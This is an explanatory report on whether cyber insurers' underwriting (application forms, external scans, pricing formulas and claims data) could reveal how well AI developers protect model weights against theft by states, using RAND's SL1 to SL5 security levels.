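# Cyber insurers as judges of resistance to state attackers

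## Why would anyone ask a cyber insurer how secure an AI developer is?

Cyber insurance pays companies for losses from attacks on their computer systems and from breaches of the data they hold. It is still a small branch of insurance. Insurers worldwide wrote nearly $15 billion of cyber premiums in 2025, according to Munich Re figures reported by S&P Global, and Munich Re expects about $28 billion by 2030. Before selling a policy, an insurer examines the customer's security to decide whether to offer coverage, on what terms and at what price, a process called underwriting.

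People who worry about the theft of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have become interested in underwriting. Companies that build the most capable AI models hold files that a hostile government might want to copy. Legislators, customers and the public have few ways to find out how well a company guards those files, and a company that published its defences in detail would help thieves. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, accepts in *Securing AI Model Weights* that developers hold much security information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". An insurer can see some of that information in confidence, and then risks its own money on its conclusions. Outsiders might therefore learn something about a company's defences from the insurer's decision.

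### How a cyber policy works

A company that wants cover usually goes to a broker, who takes its application to insurers. The application typically asks about network protections, access controls (such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), backups, staff awareness and the handling of private data, according to *Market Incentives* (Decker, 2024), a case study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. If a company attests to a safeguard it does not have, the insurer may be able to void the cover.

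A policy sets a premium (the price), a limit (the most the insurer will pay) and a deductible (the first part of any loss, which the customer pays). Exclusions are losses the insurer does not cover. First-party cover is for the customer's own losses, such as lost business while its systems are down, and third-party cover is for claims that others bring against the customer. Cyber policies typically exclude property damage, bodily injury, product recalls and environmental harm.

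Some companies buy a standalone policy written specifically for cyberattacks, while others add a cyber clause to a broader policy. American insurance regulators distinguish the two in the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). Older property and liability policies often did not mention cyberattacks, so neither insurers nor customers could be sure what was covered. Insurers developed standalone policies partly to end that confusion.

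Suppose a company has a $5 million deductible and a limit of $100 million above it. If an attack costs $30 million, the company pays the first $5 million and the insurer pays the other $25 million. If it costs $150 million, the insurer pays $100 million and the company pays the other $50 million. Before paying anything, the insurer will want to know what happened, whether the policy covers that kind of loss, and whether an exclusion applies. Disputes over exclusions can be expensive. The drugmaker Merck fought its insurers in court over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack fell under a war exclusion, a clause that removes coverage for losses from war or hostile government acts.

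Large companies rarely get all their cover from one insurer, because individual policies have modest limits. They stack policies, so one insurer might pay the first $10 million of a loss and another the next $10 million. The average total limit for large companies is about $120 million in the United States and $90 million in Europe, according to Swiss Re figures in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads*. Swiss Re's claims database records an average of ten losses a year above the average US limit.

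Security is only one influence on the premium. As Decker explains, insurers also adjust it for the deductible, limit and exclusions, for how much they want to insure the customer's industry, for other business they do with the customer, for competition, and for what they can earn by investing premiums before they have to pay claims. Two insurers with the same opinion of a company's defences can therefore quote different prices.

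Insurers buy reinsurance, in which another company takes on part of their risk in return for part of the premium. Cyber is one of the lines in which they rely on it most heavily, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, because of accumulation risk, which is the danger that one event causes losses for many of an insurer's customers at once. Unlike a fire, a flaw in widely used software can expose companies in Manchester and Osaka on the same morning. An insurer covering a company therefore has to consider both how badly that company might suffer and how many others would suffer with it.

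### Lloyd's of London

Much of what follows concerns Lloyd's, which is a marketplace rather than an insurance company. Lloyd's describes its structure in *How the market works*. Members provide the capital. They include insurance groups, listed companies and individuals, though most of the money comes from corporate groups. One or more members form a syndicate, which accepts the risks. A separate company, the managing agent, runs the syndicate for its members and employs the underwriters who price policies. Brokers bring in customers, and negotiations often take place face to face in the Lloyd's building.

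Legally a syndicate lasts for one year, but most continue from year to year, with members free to stay or leave. Each syndicate chooses how much risk it wants, arranges its own reinsurance and manages its own claims. Underwriters at two syndicates can therefore disagree about the same company. A managing agent can also authorise outside firms, known as coverholders, to accept risks on a syndicate's behalf, so the person who assesses the customer may not work at Lloyd's.

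The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees the market and protects its reputation. It can set rules for everyone who trades there, but it does not carry the risk of individual policies as a syndicate does. One of its rules, in force since 2023, concerns the exclusion of state-backed cyberattacks.

### What a state would steal, and what might stop it

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold the model's abilities. For a leading model, they fill terabytes of storage. Producing them takes vast amounts of computing, data and research, but using them is cheap. RAND cites figures from 2024: reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to process roughly 750 words with a finished model. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run them and knowledge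 of the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. The thief might be able to infer that architecture from the weights.

For a state the attraction is easy to see. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, observe that a stolen weight file gives an adversary a working capability at once. The adversary can run the model and adapt it with no further research of its own, and may also discover some of the techniques that went into it. It can do this out of the developer's sight, without the monitoring and restrictions that ordinary customers face. The theft is a matter of copying, so the developer keeps its own file and its service can carry on as before. (Where a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, there is nothing left to protect.)

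RAND's 2024 study offers a scale for how hard such a theft would be. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, planting job applicants, tampering with supplies and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by people, time, money and existing access, and asked experts how feasible each method was for each class. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A defence generally enters at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, and each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

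| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the operation | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, external security reviews |
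| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or a disloyal employee with access | Software that makes weights harder to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
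| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | A completely isolated network for stored weights, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

State attackers thus appear on the scale twice, at SL4 and SL5. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while an SL5-type operation is one of the handful that such a country cares about most. A developer could withstand SL4-type operations and still lose its weights to a government that had made stealing them a priority.

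RAND is less confident about the higher levels. It defines a system at each of the first four levels as one that can "likely" thwart the relevant attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to attain it. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 defences would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even with full access, an assessor who rates a system SL4 or SL5 is therefore making an expert judgement about attackers who conceal much of what they can do.

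The scale has changed little since then. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers AI data centres and is based on RAND's top level. It brings the 2024 definition closer to something a developer could build, and leaves the class of attacker unchanged. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five levels and the five classes of attacker, but relabelled the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights. They also added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind the models. The original labels, SL1 to SL5, remain the simplest for weights.

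### The case for asking insurers

The most obvious argument is financial. A consultant who passes a weak company still collects a fee, but an insurer that misjudges a customer may have to pay for the mistake. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) extends the argument beyond the first decision to sell. Once an insurer has issued a policy, it saves money whenever the customer's risk falls, so it has reason to monitor the customer and press for improvements. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the research predates the job.

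An insurer with thousands of customers can also compare the safeguards they reported with the claims they later made, whereas a security chief knows one organisation well. Decker reports that the broker Marsh has used claims data and client questionnaires in this way to identify the controls that reduce losses. Because insurers can make a safeguard a condition of cover, what they learn from one customer's loss can become a requirement for the rest.

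Insurers have promoted safety in other fields before. When Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s and fires became more costly, Trout writes, fire insurers encouraged building in brick, spread methods of prevention and improved firefighters' equipment. Property insurers later paid for standards and certification for electrical goods. Boiler insurers combined cover with inspection from early on, as the name of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, shows. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that insurers influence AI developers in the same way, by tying premiums to safety standards and certification.

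It is hard to say how much credit insurers deserve for these improvements, because machinery, building methods and the law were changing at the same time. Sceptics add that insurance can make people careless because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout concedes the danger but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where people had too little reason to take care. For example, a homeowner who builds in brick gets nothing for protecting the neighbours from fire, but an insurer that covers the whole street would pay fewer claims as a result.

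The precedents suggest that insurers can raise the general standard of safety across many customers, but an outsider wants to know whether a particular AI developer could withstand a particular kind of attacker. Philadelphia's insurers could make the city safer without anyone being able to tell from a premium whether a given house would survive a given fire. Unlike a fire, a human attacker can also study the inspector's checklist and plan around it.

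### Four conditions for an informative verdict

An insurer's decision is evidence of a developer's security only if the insurer would have treated a weaker developer differently. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer could withstand a state attacker, then learns that an insurer has offered it standard terms. If the insurer would offer those terms to 90 percent of strong developers and 90 percent of weak ones, the outsider's estimate should stay at 20 percent. If it would offer them to 90 percent of strong developers but only 30 percent of weak ones, the estimate should rise to about 43 percent.

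For a verdict to have that kind of value to outsiders, four conditions must hold:

1. The insurer must bear the loss in question. The financial argument works only for losses that would cost the insurer money, and an insurer that would pay nothing after a theft of weights by a state has no financial reason to estimate how likely one is.

2. The insurer must be able to observe the relevant defences. Against the attackers at SL4 and SL5 these include hardware, buildings, suppliers and the vetting of staff, as well as software. It needs enough access and expertise to tell a defence that would hold from one that merely exists on paper.

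3. What the insurer observes must change its terms. It may refuse cover, charge more, lower the limit or demand a safeguard. This does not follow automatically from the insurer's wish to make a profit: as Trout points out, cyber insurance can be profitable overall even when insurers price individual customers crudely, by such things as size and industry.

4. Other people must be able to learn the terms. An insurance policy is a private contract, and the bare fact that a company has one reveals little. An outsider would need to know at least the limit, the price, the main exclusions and any safeguards that the insurer required, and would need to hear of refusals as well as sales.

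## How do underwriters judge a company's security, and how well does it predict claims?

Underwriters learn about a company's defences mainly from a form the company fills in and from automated scans of its systems, run over the internet. For large companies, they also use interviews and documents.

### What the application form asks

Insurers keep most of their methods private, but to get a state licence for a cyber policy in the US, they have to file its wording, application form and pricing formula with the state's regulator, and the public can read the filings. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, made between 2007 and 2017. They contained 34 distinct application forms, which together covered 118 topics. The median form had 26 questions and the longest nearly 70.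 Three forms were enough to cover 78 percent of the topics, so insurers were asking much the same things.

On one of the more detailed forms, which the researchers labelled POL-18, the applicant lists its websites and fixed internet addresses, and ticks the kinds of sensitive information it holds about other people, such as medical or credit card records. It states its system security budget and how it divides the money between preventing, detecting and responding to incidents. No other form in the study had a question about the budget. The applicant also reports whether its contracts make outside service providers responsible for protecting its data, and whether it runs vulnerability scans or penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) against all parts of its network, and how often.

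Only 21 of the 118 topics were technical, while 51 concerned policies and procedures. Insurers asked in detail about personal records and payment cards because leaks of such data led to expensive lawsuits. Claims then rose sharply in 2019 and 2020 because of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers began to care more about whether an intruder could get in, spread and stop the business from working.

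Applications now focus on a few safeguards. Multifactor authentication, which few older forms mentioned, guards against stolen passwords, as a consultant explained in the Journal of Accountancy. Endpoint detection and response software watches laptops and servers for suspicious behaviour and can cut off an infected machine. Backups let a company restore its files without paying a ransom, unless the intruder can reach the backups too. Patching means installing fixes for known flaws.

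Insurers also ask about privileged accounts, which can change other systems. *A Guide to Basic Controls Demonstrating Cyber Preparedness*, from the insurance broker Lockton, advises companies to inventory them regularly. Domain administrator accounts can alter almost anything in an organisation's systems, and local administrator accounts can do the same on a single device. Service accounts run automated tasks with no person involved, so they are easy to forget.

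### What the form leaves out

Most questions establish whether a safeguard exists but reveal little about how well it works. Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers commonly asked on their forms whether a company had a security policy, but hardly ever what the policy said. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the examples of a company that encrypts its data badly and one that introduces multifactor authentication but overlooks some old accounts. The second company can answer "yes" in good faith when asked whether it uses multifactor authentication, and an attacker can still get in through one of those accounts.

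The older forms also gathered little about the layout of a company's systems or their dependence on other companies. Some covered only the number of computers or internet addresses. Fixed wording also creates errors. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a focus group with 12 insurance professionals based in Britain, some of whom complained about yes-or-no questions such as whether a company performs penetration tests quarterly. A company that tests every month might feel obliged to tick "no".

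Underwriters learn more about larger customers. The participants said insurers often have only the form for a small company, because there are too many such customers to examine closely and a long inquiry would put them off. They use the number of employees as a rough guide to how many computers the company has and how many people might fall for a fraudulent email. For a large company, underwriters may meet the chief information security officer, hear presentations and read reports. One participant considered the impressions from such interviews at least as important as anything quantifiable. Underwriters notice things such as how rigorous the answers are and whether they reflect current technology.

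An experienced underwriter may well learn more from an hour's conversation than from 70 tick-boxes, but the resulting judgement is hard for anyone else to check, and commercial pressure influences it. According to the same focus group, insurers will often accept a customer unless the risk is clearly unacceptable, and then add protective measures.

### When an answer is wrong

In July 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy it had issued that spring. The customer, an Illinois electronics manufacturer called International Control Services, had told Travelers that it used multifactor authentication, and its chief executive had signed a statement saying so. Ransomware hit the company in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that the company used multifactor authentication to protect its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, but not its servers.

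Travelers asked for rescission, which cancels a contract as though it had never existed. It argued that the company's statement had misled it into issuing the policy. In August the two sides agreed to rescind the policy, so the court never decided the disputed facts.

Travelers discovered the problem only because an attack led it to look. Until then, its file contained a signed assurance identical to one that a fully protected company could have given. The right to rescind the policy gives applicants a reason to answer carefully, but it also protects the insurer financially when they don't, so the insurer has less reason to check beforehand.

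Applicants often answer insurers' questions incorrectly, either because they misunderstand them or because they want to mislead, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI systems. The group, which includes several people from insurers and brokers, prefers certification and audits. Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025) write in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* that some questions have no reliable answer, because companies often approve a single budget for information technology, for example, and cannot say how much of it they spend on security. The cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying what customers report, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and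 Adoption*.

### Looking from the outside

An external scan gives the insurer information that does not depend on the customer's word. The scanner identifies the domains and internet addresses that belong to the customer. It contacts those addresses and records the services that respond, the software they run and their security settings. It then checks the software against lists of known flaws. Scanning companies may also search collections of stolen passwords for those of the customer's employees.

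Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell ratings based on this kind of information. Bitsight gives a number, like a credit score, while SecurityScorecard gives a letter from A to F. Broadly, they sort the findings into categories such as patching and email security, give more weight to serious problems, and combine the categories into one grade. They also adjust for company size, since a company with 10,000 computers will have more flaws than one with ten.

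A single grade can hide a serious weakness. If two of a company's 400 internet-facing machines run remote-access software with a dangerous flaw, its average may still look excellent, but an insurer worried about ransomware would want to know about those two machines. A scan can also miss equipment or attribute another company's equipment to the customer, and it cannot show whether backups work or whether internal systems require multifactor authentication.

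Scans take minutes, so an insurer can repeat them throughout the year. Trout and colleagues describe a shift towards "active insurance", in which the insurer scans continuously, alerts customers to new problems and helps them respond. Some insurers also have arrangements with large cloud companies, which already hold data on how customers' systems are configured. These methods have made it cheaper to insure small and medium-sized businesses, but insurers still examine large companies with complicated risks more closely.

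A yearly check goes out of date quickly. The average time attackers take to exploit a flaw has fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike in Hinton (2026), *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, a trade journalist's account of the American regulators' latest annual report. Meanwhile, the share of critical flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack that organisations fully fixed fell from 38 percent to 26 percent. A company could answer every question truthfully and have a dangerous flaw a day later. An insurer that scans continuously might spot the flaw and warn the company, but the company still has to fix it.

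### From answers to a price

Some insurers hardly use this information when they set the premium. Slides by Romanosky and colleagues reproduce several pricing schemes from the filings. In the simplest, for small businesses, the insurer assumed a 0.20 percent chance each year of a computer attack costing $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. To keep 35 percent of the premium as profit, the insurer charged $153, whatever the customer's industry or defences.

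Other insurers start with a base rate that depends on the company's revenue or assets, then multiply it by factors for the limit, the industry and the company's answers to questions about its security. For example, a data aggregator, a business that collects and combines information from many sources, might have $300 million in assets and want a $10 million limit.

| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
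|---|---|---|
| Base rate for assets of $250 million to $500 million | | $8,500 |
| Limit of $10 million | × 4.786 | $40,681 |
| Industry: data aggregators | × 1.20 | $48,817 |
| Best answers on security policy | × 0.80 | $39,054 |
| Or worst answers on security policy | × 1.20 | $58,581 |

The tables used in this calculation may come from different insurers' filings, so the result is an illustration, not a price any insurer quoted. The calculation also leaves out other factors, such as the deductible and past claims.

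The security adjustment in the table depends only on whether the company maintains an information security policy and whether it reviews the policy at least once a year. The underwriter chooses a factor between 0.80 and 0.90 if the company does both, between 0.95 and 1.05 if it does one, and between 1.10 and 1.20 if it does neither. At the extremes, a company that does both pays a third less than one that does neither.

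Company size has a much larger effect. The base rate in the same table rises ninefold, from $5,000 for the smallest companies to $45,000 for those with assets approaching $100 billion. The industry factors shown range only from 0.85 to 1.20.

Security could still matter a lot in such a formula, because the insurer multiplies its adjustments together. The filing has at least five numbered sections of security questions. If five sections each had a range of 0.80 to 1.20, the worst applicant would pay about 7.6 times as much as the best. But a company can earn much of the discount with documents. The two questions about the security policy, for example, would not distinguish a company that follows its policy from one that ignores it.

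The factors came largely from judgement. One insurer said in its filing that it set its rates by analysing those of its main competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues paraphrased as "We're using someone else's guess." Another took its limit factors from a professional liability product, and a third estimated the trend in losses from ten years of claims in fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage money for others. A factor of 0.80 for having a security policy therefore does not mean the insurer had found 20 percent fewer losses among companies that had one.

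These filings are at least nine years old, and insurers now have more claims data and better scanning tools. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers now routinely offer discounts of up to 25 percent to customers with excellent security, including multifactor authentication, endpoint detection and strong backups. A 25 percent discount on $48,817 would save the data aggregator above about $12,200 a year, a small fraction of one security engineer's salary.

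The filings also cover a shrinking part of the market. According to Hinton, insurers selling licensed products wrote only 28 percent of American cyber premiums in 2025. The rest came from surplus lines insurers, who sell more specialised cover under looser rules. The public formulas are therefore a poor guide to what a large company with unusual risks would pay.

### Which answers predict claims?

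In 2023, Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, published results from its comparison of questionnaires and claims. The strongest predictor was hardening, which means applying secure settings to servers, operating systems and other software. Companies that did this were about 5.6 times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that didn't. Fixing serious flaws within seven days roughly halved the likelihood. Multifactor authentication reduced it by a factor of about 1.4, even when a company used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

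Suppose 10 percent of companies without multifactor authentication have an incident in a given year. If the rate is 1.4 times lower among companies with it, about 7 percent of them would have one. That difference is useful to an insurer with thousands of customers, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether any one of them will have an incident. The difference also may not be due to hardening itself, because companies that harden their systems probably take other precautions too.

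A 2024 research review by Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour helps explain the modest result for multifactor authentication. Multifactor authentication worked well for individual accounts, but patchy implementation made it less effective across whole organisations. The most effective measure across the studies was reducing the number of systems exposed to attack, followed by fixing flaws promptly. Woods and Seymour concluded that effectiveness depends more on how a company implements a safeguard than on whether it has one. If they are right, the yes-or-no question is the wrong way to assess a safeguard. Both have worked for Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' systems, but their conclusion also fits what happened at International Control Services.

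External ratings have some predictive value as well. In 2022 Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents and claims, and found statistically significant correlations for 14 of Bitsight's measures, including the overall rating. But even a weak relationship can be statistically significant in a sample that large, so underwriters cannot work out how much to charge from this finding alone. Both companies also stood to gain from a positive result, since Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh sells advice and arranges insurance.

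Guo and colleagues took a broader approach, combining public records of cyber incidents with 527 facts about the organisations involved, supplied by a data company called Carpe Data. Their models made better predictions with these facts than with revenue and industry alone. The models could predict with reasonable accuracy whether an organisation would suffer certain kinds of incident, but were less accurate at predicting how many. Some of the useful information came from customer reviews, which may help to identify companies that are busy, well known or badly run, but do not measure defences. A model can therefore predict incidents fairly well and still be a poor guide to how a company would fare against a determined intruder.

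An insurer also learns slowly from any single customer's claims. Chubb, the largest American cyber insurer by 2024 premium, recently had about 10 claims a year for every 100 policies among customers with revenues of at least $1 billion, according to figures that Hinton reports. If strong companies had a 5 percent chance of a claim each year and weak ones 15 percent, a year without a claim would be only about 1.1 times as likely for a strong company as for a weak one, and ten such years in a row only about three times as likely. During those ten years the company would probably replace much of its technology, and attackers would change their methods.

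Claims are also an incomplete measure of security because they arise only from attacks that someone notices and that the policy might cover. A state stealing files would try to avoid notice.

### The dispute over pricing

Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that most insurers base premiums on revenue and industry because assessing security is too difficult. Attackers change tactics, so last year's losses don't reliably predict next year's. Most insurers lack the expertise for a proper technical inspection, and a competitor that skips the inspection can charge less. Schwarcz and Wolff believe customers learn that better security will hardly affect their premiums.

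Trout replies that continuous scanning has reduced the information problem and that insurers now agree on requiring certain safeguards. The two positions are partly compatible, because an insurer can require multifactor authentication of every customer and then set premiums by revenue and industry. An observer could then infer from an offer of cover that a customer met a minimum standard, but could learn little from the price about how far the customer exceeded it.

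Trout and colleagues also argue from loss ratios, which are claims as a share of premiums. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29 percent over several years. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They infer that pricing alone could not explain the difference, so careful selection of customers, required safeguards and advice must account for part of it.

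Sorting insurers by each year's results produces a gap between the best and worst groups even if all the insurers are equally skilled and some are just lucky. Trout and colleagues appear to have sorted them this way. The five lowest and five highest loss ratios in the NAIC table for 2024 average 24 and 85 percent, which match figures in their comparison. To show skill, the same insurers would have to do well repeatedly.

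The regulators' tables allow a rough test. These are the five groups with the lowest loss ratios among the top 20 in NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024), with their results a year later.

| Insurer group | Loss ratio in 2023 | Loss ratio in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starr | 0% | 96% |
| AmTrust | 5% | 48% |
| Hartford | 11% | 12% |
| Beazley | 18% | 9% |
| Intact | 19% | Outside the top 20 |

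Starr went from the lowest ratio to the highest in one year, then back to under 4 percent in 2025. Such swings probably reflect a few large claims, or the timing of the accounts, more than changes in its customers' security. Only Hartford and Beazley stayed among the lowest five. Across the 18 groups in both years' tables, the correlation between the 2023 and 2024 ratios is about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without Starr, it is about 0.4. Two years are too few to settle whether good results generally persist, but they offer little support for the idea.

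Beazley's results best support Trout's side. It combines insurance with extensive help preventing losses, and its loss ratio was still only 16 percent in 2025. At-Bay also makes security services and scanning central to its business, yet its loss ratio rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2025.

Even a persistently low loss ratio would not show that an insurer had chosen safer customers, because the ratio also depends on prices and the type of policy sold. If two insurers each expect $400 in claims from a typical customer, but one charges $1,000 and the other $800, their expected loss ratios are 40 and 50 percent even though their customers are equally secure. In 2025 the loss ratio was 57 percent on primary policies, which pay first after a loss, but 19 percent on endorsements, which add a small amount of cyber cover to another policy. An insurer that sold mostly endorsements would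 therefore look better at choosing customers than one that sold mostly primary policies.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which losses among insured companies grew by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250 percent. Insurers may have helped their customers improve, but the insured companies may also have been more careful to begin with, or insurers may have turned away the worst applicants.

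An outsider can treat an insurer's decision to cover a company as evidence of good security only if the insurer chooses customers for their security, even though making customers safer would do more to reduce cyberattacks. An insurer could also keep its losses low by avoiding hospitals and other frequent targets, without being able to tell a well-defended hospital from a badly defended one. None of these loss ratios distinguishes choosing secure customers from avoiding frequent targets.

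### Falling prices, rising claims

Recent prices show how much premiums can change for reasons unrelated to an individual customer's security. American cyber insurers' overall loss ratio rose from 48.7 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2025, according to the 2026 NAIC report that Hinton summarises. Yet American cyber insurance rates fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row. Insurers raised prices at once when losses rose after the pandemic's ransomware surge. This time the price cuts have accelerated, according to an analyst at AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, who spoke to Reinsurance News.

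Insurers based in the United States received 56,323 claims in 2025, an increase of 20 percent. The number of policies grew by 33 percent, so claims per 100 policies fell from roughly 1.07 to 0.96. Most of the new policies were endorsements with small amounts of cover, so this drop does not mean that the average customer became safer. Endorsements now make up 63 percent of policies but only 4 percent of premiums.

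Chubb's large customers are a clearer example of rising costs. Their claims fell from 15 to about 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the expected cost per policy rose from $330,000 to around $440,000. An insurer that looked only at the number of claims per policy would have thought the risk was falling.

A company may pay less for cyber insurance this year than last without having improved its security, because many insurers are competing for limited business. Total American premiums rose 3.5 percent to $9.46 billion, but Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that AM Best considers the market basically flat, because the apparent growth came from Beazley moving business from an offshore company to the United States.

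Competition can also weaken the conditions that insurers attach to cover, because a customer that finds one insurer's demands too expensive can apply to another. Trout and colleagues argue that underwriters find it harder to insist on good security when prices are low and customers have plenty of choice. They believe insurers could have spread multifactor authentication much earlier, and lessened the ransomware surge, if reinsurers and market authorities had pressed them to agree on minimum requirements.

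## Can questionnaires and scans price an attack by a state?

To set a price, an insurer estimates how often it will have to pay (the frequency) and how much it will pay each time (the severity). Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. The insurer then adds its running costs and a margin in case the estimates are wrong:

premium = (frequency × severity) + running costs + margin for uncertainty

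Insurers can draw on experience with ordinary attacks on large companies. Chubb's recent claims from large customers imply an expected loss of about $440,000 per policy. Suppose an insurer estimates that a successful attack by a state would cost it $50 million, and that the yearly chance of one is between 0.2 and 5 percent. The expected loss could then be anywhere from $100,000 to $2.5 million. A 25 percent discount for good security is small compared with that 25-fold range.

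The insurer could narrow that range if it knew how often states attack companies of this kind and how often they succeed against particular defences. For other attacks, it would start with past claims.

### What the claims contain

Major cyber insurers pool data on claims through an organisation called CyberAcuView. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examines 69,683 US claims from this pool, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. About 38,000 had recorded losses. Half of those cost more than $83,000, and one in 40 cost more than $5 million. Among companies with revenues above $250 million, the equivalent figures were $283,000 and $22 million.

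The study contains a lot of information about crime. It sorts incidents into ransomware, business email compromise (in which criminals typically pose as a supplier and redirect a payment), and attacks or failures at suppliers. It has no category for espionage, so readers can't identify any claims that arose from a state's theft of secrets.

The study also divides losses into four types: money that goes to the attacker, lost business, response and recovery costs, and liability to others. None of them covers the value of a stolen secret. A company that lost its most important files to a spy might claim for the investigation and legal costs, and the incident would look modest in the records.

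Loss figures from insurance claims might show no loss from an attack by a state. Verizon leaves out of its loss figures any claim for which the insurer paid nothing and set nothing aside, because all that is known about the loss is that it was below the deductible. If a company with a $5 million deductible spent $3 million investigating a theft by a state, Verizon's figures would omit its claim.

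Even for incidents that insurers do pay for, claims understate the damage. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports a comparison by Cyberwrite, which sells risk models to insurers. In ten severe cases at large companies, the full loss was about 2 to 140 times the $22 million mark. Cyberwrite chose the cases for their severity, so the comparison does not show how often such losses occur. One case was the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which cost more than $1.4 billion and for which American prosecutors later charged four members of China's military. A state's theft of personal records can therefore be very expensive for the victim, because lawsuits and regulators follow. Theft of model weights may not bring those costs, because weights contain no list of customers to notify.

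### Why espionage rarely becomes a claim

Records of breaches cover more kinds of attacker than insurance claims do. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on forensic firms, law enforcement agencies, insurance companies and brokers, and covers more than 22,000 breaches from late 2024 to late 2025. *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of Verizon's figures by the security company Positive Technologies, reports that money was a motive in 88 percent of breaches and espionage in 13 percent, with some breaches having both motives. Verizon found that state-affiliated groups were behind close to 15 percent of breaches by outsiders.

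Espionage was a motive in 71 percent of breaches at utilities, 16 percent in the information sector and 5 percent in professional services. The standard industrial classification puts software publishing in the information sector and scientific research in professional services. An AI developer could fit either category, so an underwriter's choice between them could triple the apparent share of breaches involving espionage.

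An insurer also cannot calculate the yearly chance of an attack from a share of known breaches alone. It would have to know how many companies were at risk and how many breaches nobody found. The share can change because people disclose more. In the previous year's report, espionage accounted for 17 percent of breaches, an increase of 163 percent, and Verizon attributed the growth mainly to publicly known cases, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The later fall to 13 percent is therefore not evidence that states spied less.

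Ransomware victims know they have been attacked. The average incident lasts 25 days and costs $5.3 million, according to Willis figures in Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). A spy who copies files leaves the business running, so the victim may not notice. It can claim only if it discovers the theft, incurs costs that the policy covers, and spends more than its deductible. After one large espionage campaign, Security Magazine predicted few claims because companies can recover only for losses they are aware of.

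### What forms and scans would have seen

Some of what insurers check does matter against state attackers. DomainTools (2025), a company that tracks internet domains, points out that about 70 percent of the espionage breaches in Verizon's 2025 report began with an exploited software flaw, compared with 20 percent of breaches overall. Attackers increasingly targeted equipment at the edge of company networks, such as the devices that let staff connect from home. Scanners can often examine that equipment from outside. A company that fixes known flaws quickly makes it harder for a state to use its easiest way in.

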